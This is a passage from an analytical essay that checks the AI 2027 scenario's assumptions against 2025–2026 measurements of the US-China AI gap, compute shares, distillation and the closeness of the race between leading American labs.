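A six-month lag could mean that China is making similar progress independently, or that its progress depends on American models. In the second case, the lag could grow quickly if Americans stopped releasing their best work.

Chinese companies could narrow the gap mainly through distillation, or training on a rival model's answers. Heffernan summarises an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that America's advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers roughly half of that. This is a second-hand account of a model's output, so it deserves caution. If it is right, the measured gap of six or seven months partly reflects how easily Chinese companies can query American models.

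By November 2026, Anthropic had stronger defences against distillation and American rules on renting chips to Chinese customers in other Asian countries were tighter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, which suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The nine-month figure is a projection rather than a measurement. It is still less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes stricter policies could bring by 2028, although the Institute for Progress figure of 13 months would just reach that range.

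In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house during 2027, so DeepCent would have had less and less to learn from. That supports the AI Futures Project's view that China would fall further behind without the theft. A steady lag in 2025 and 2026, when American companies sold access to most of their best models, is weak evidence that the lag would stay steady once they stopped.

Some people want a larger lead so that American companies can slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. Taken literally, the measurements imply that American companies could lose up to about six months by slowing down, three times OpenBrain's lead at the branch point. But *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a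 clear answer.

### What released models can't show

All of these measurements could understate the leads that matter in the scenario, where OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house, but only if some projects hold models back for longer than others. If two companies each wait three months before a release, the gap between their public models equals the gap between their private ones.

The measured gap between the United States and China probably understates the American lead. Chinese companies release most of their best models for anyone to download, and a company that wants users and attention has little reason to wait. American companies sometimes hold a model back for safety or commercial reasons. For example, AISI saw a large jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026, but the model isn't in the list of scores behind Epoch AI's trend. Anthropic takes first place on that list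 only in June, with Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already as good as the best released models, both Anthropic's position and the American lead were stronger that spring than the list shows.

It is much less clear whether secrecy hides a larger or smaller gap between American companies. Either OpenAI or Anthropic could be holding back the better model, so a public gap of under two months might really be four or five months, or the other company might be ahead. This makes AI 2027's lead of three to nine months hard to rule out for the top two companies, but it isn't evidence for that range.

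### Who has the chips

In the scenario, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it said it was unsure of the real figure but that 12% still seemed reasonable. Newer estimates are roughly half that.

In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put American AI compute at about 16 times China's. At that ratio, if the United States has 75% of the world total, as the AI Futures Project estimated for 2024, China has a little under 5%. In the *AI 2027* scenario, American companies have only seven times as much compute as China in August 2027.

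American companies also lead in spending. In 2025, the AI Futures Project calculated that American companies added 6.4 times as much compute a year as Chinese ones. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will spend $764 billion in 2026 and the largest Chinese ones $102 billion. The ratio is 7.5 in dollars, or 12 in compute if Chinese companies pay 60% more for it, as the AI Futures Project assumed. These budgets include buildings and other equipment, so the ratio for chips alone could differ.

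Total supply has also grown a little faster than the scenario's forecast. The AI Futures Project expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. That is more than the 1.5 million China adds in the scenario during the whole year to mid-2026.

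China's exact share is still uncertain, because estimates that include rented and smuggled chips will be higher than those that don't. The number of smuggled chips may be large, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The 12% estimate could be right, but it is probably near the top of the plausible range.

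If DeepCent had 5% of the world's compute instead of 10%, it would have a quarter of OpenBrain's compute in August 2027 instead of half. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption about how compute affects research speed, it would then work at about 58% of OpenBrain's pace instead of 76%. In the five months after it gets Agent-2 working, DeepCent would make as much progress as OpenBrain makes in 2.9 months. Including the month of setup, it would be about three months behind in August rather than two. Halving China's chips would add only about a month to the lag because most of DeepCent's progress comes from the stolen model.

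OpenBrain's 20% share is harder to check. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, owned over two thirds of the world's AI compute, an average of at least 13% each. They rent out many of their chips, so a developer with several large suppliers could use 20% by August 2027, even though that is more than the average hyperscaler owns. But this would require the concentration that the AI Futures Project predicted, and the 2026 figures don't show whether that is happening.

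### Harms's objection to a single leader

Max Harms thought it was "very wrong" to treat OpenBrain's rivals as three or more months behind, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others were close together and competition between them was a large part of the story. He expected that in January 2027 rivals would be training models less than two months behind the leader's.

AI 2027 argues that the gap could widen because the company with the best AI can use it to speed up its own research. Harms thought other forces would help the followers keep up, since researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI had once been clearly ahead and lost its lead, and he expected the same to happen to later leaders.

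Kokotajlo accepted part of this. He said he had come to think over the previous six months that the race was closer than he had realised, which counted against this aspect of AI 2027. He also noted that the group's tabletop exercises keep the companies separate. But he still thought the single leader was a reasonable guess. Even if the race was close then because OpenAI had faltered, he expected regression to the mean to give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

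Regression to the mean is the tendency for an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If the top two companies are usually four months apart and happen to be one month apart today, the gap will probably be wider next year. The argument is valid, but it depends on what gap is usual. GPT-4's year in the lead raises the average a lot, and no model has had a similar lead since. If the conditions that allowed it have gone, close races are now usual, and regression to the mean gives no reason to expect a wider gap.

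Kokotajlo's "couple of months" fits the recent data quite well. On days when OpenAI set a new record, its lead averaged about two months, a figure that doesn't depend on a regression. OpenAI was also in first place most of the time. But the scenario gives the leader three to nine months, so his reply defends the idea of a leader with a smaller lead than the scenario does.

Regression also can't explain why the same company would stay ahead all the way to superintelligence, or why the other American companies would be six months behind in July 2027. AI 2027 explains both by assuming that the leader's AIs speed up its research faster than ideas leak out. The scores so far show no sign of this. If leads were growing, rivals should be taking longer to catch up, but GPT-5.5 Pro stayed ahead for only a month and a half, less than any of the other four models in the table. A handful of releases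 can't show a trend, though, and the effect may be too weak to see yet. Kokotajlo's median estimate in 2026 was that AI had doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies, and coding is only one part of research.

Harms was right about the top two companies but too confident about the rest, at least judging by what Google, xAI and Meta had released by August 2026. Veld's scenario, with its close American rivals and a more distant DeepCent, best matches the measurements. Its starting point has three companies at the front instead of two, but is otherwise close to the actual situation in September 2026.
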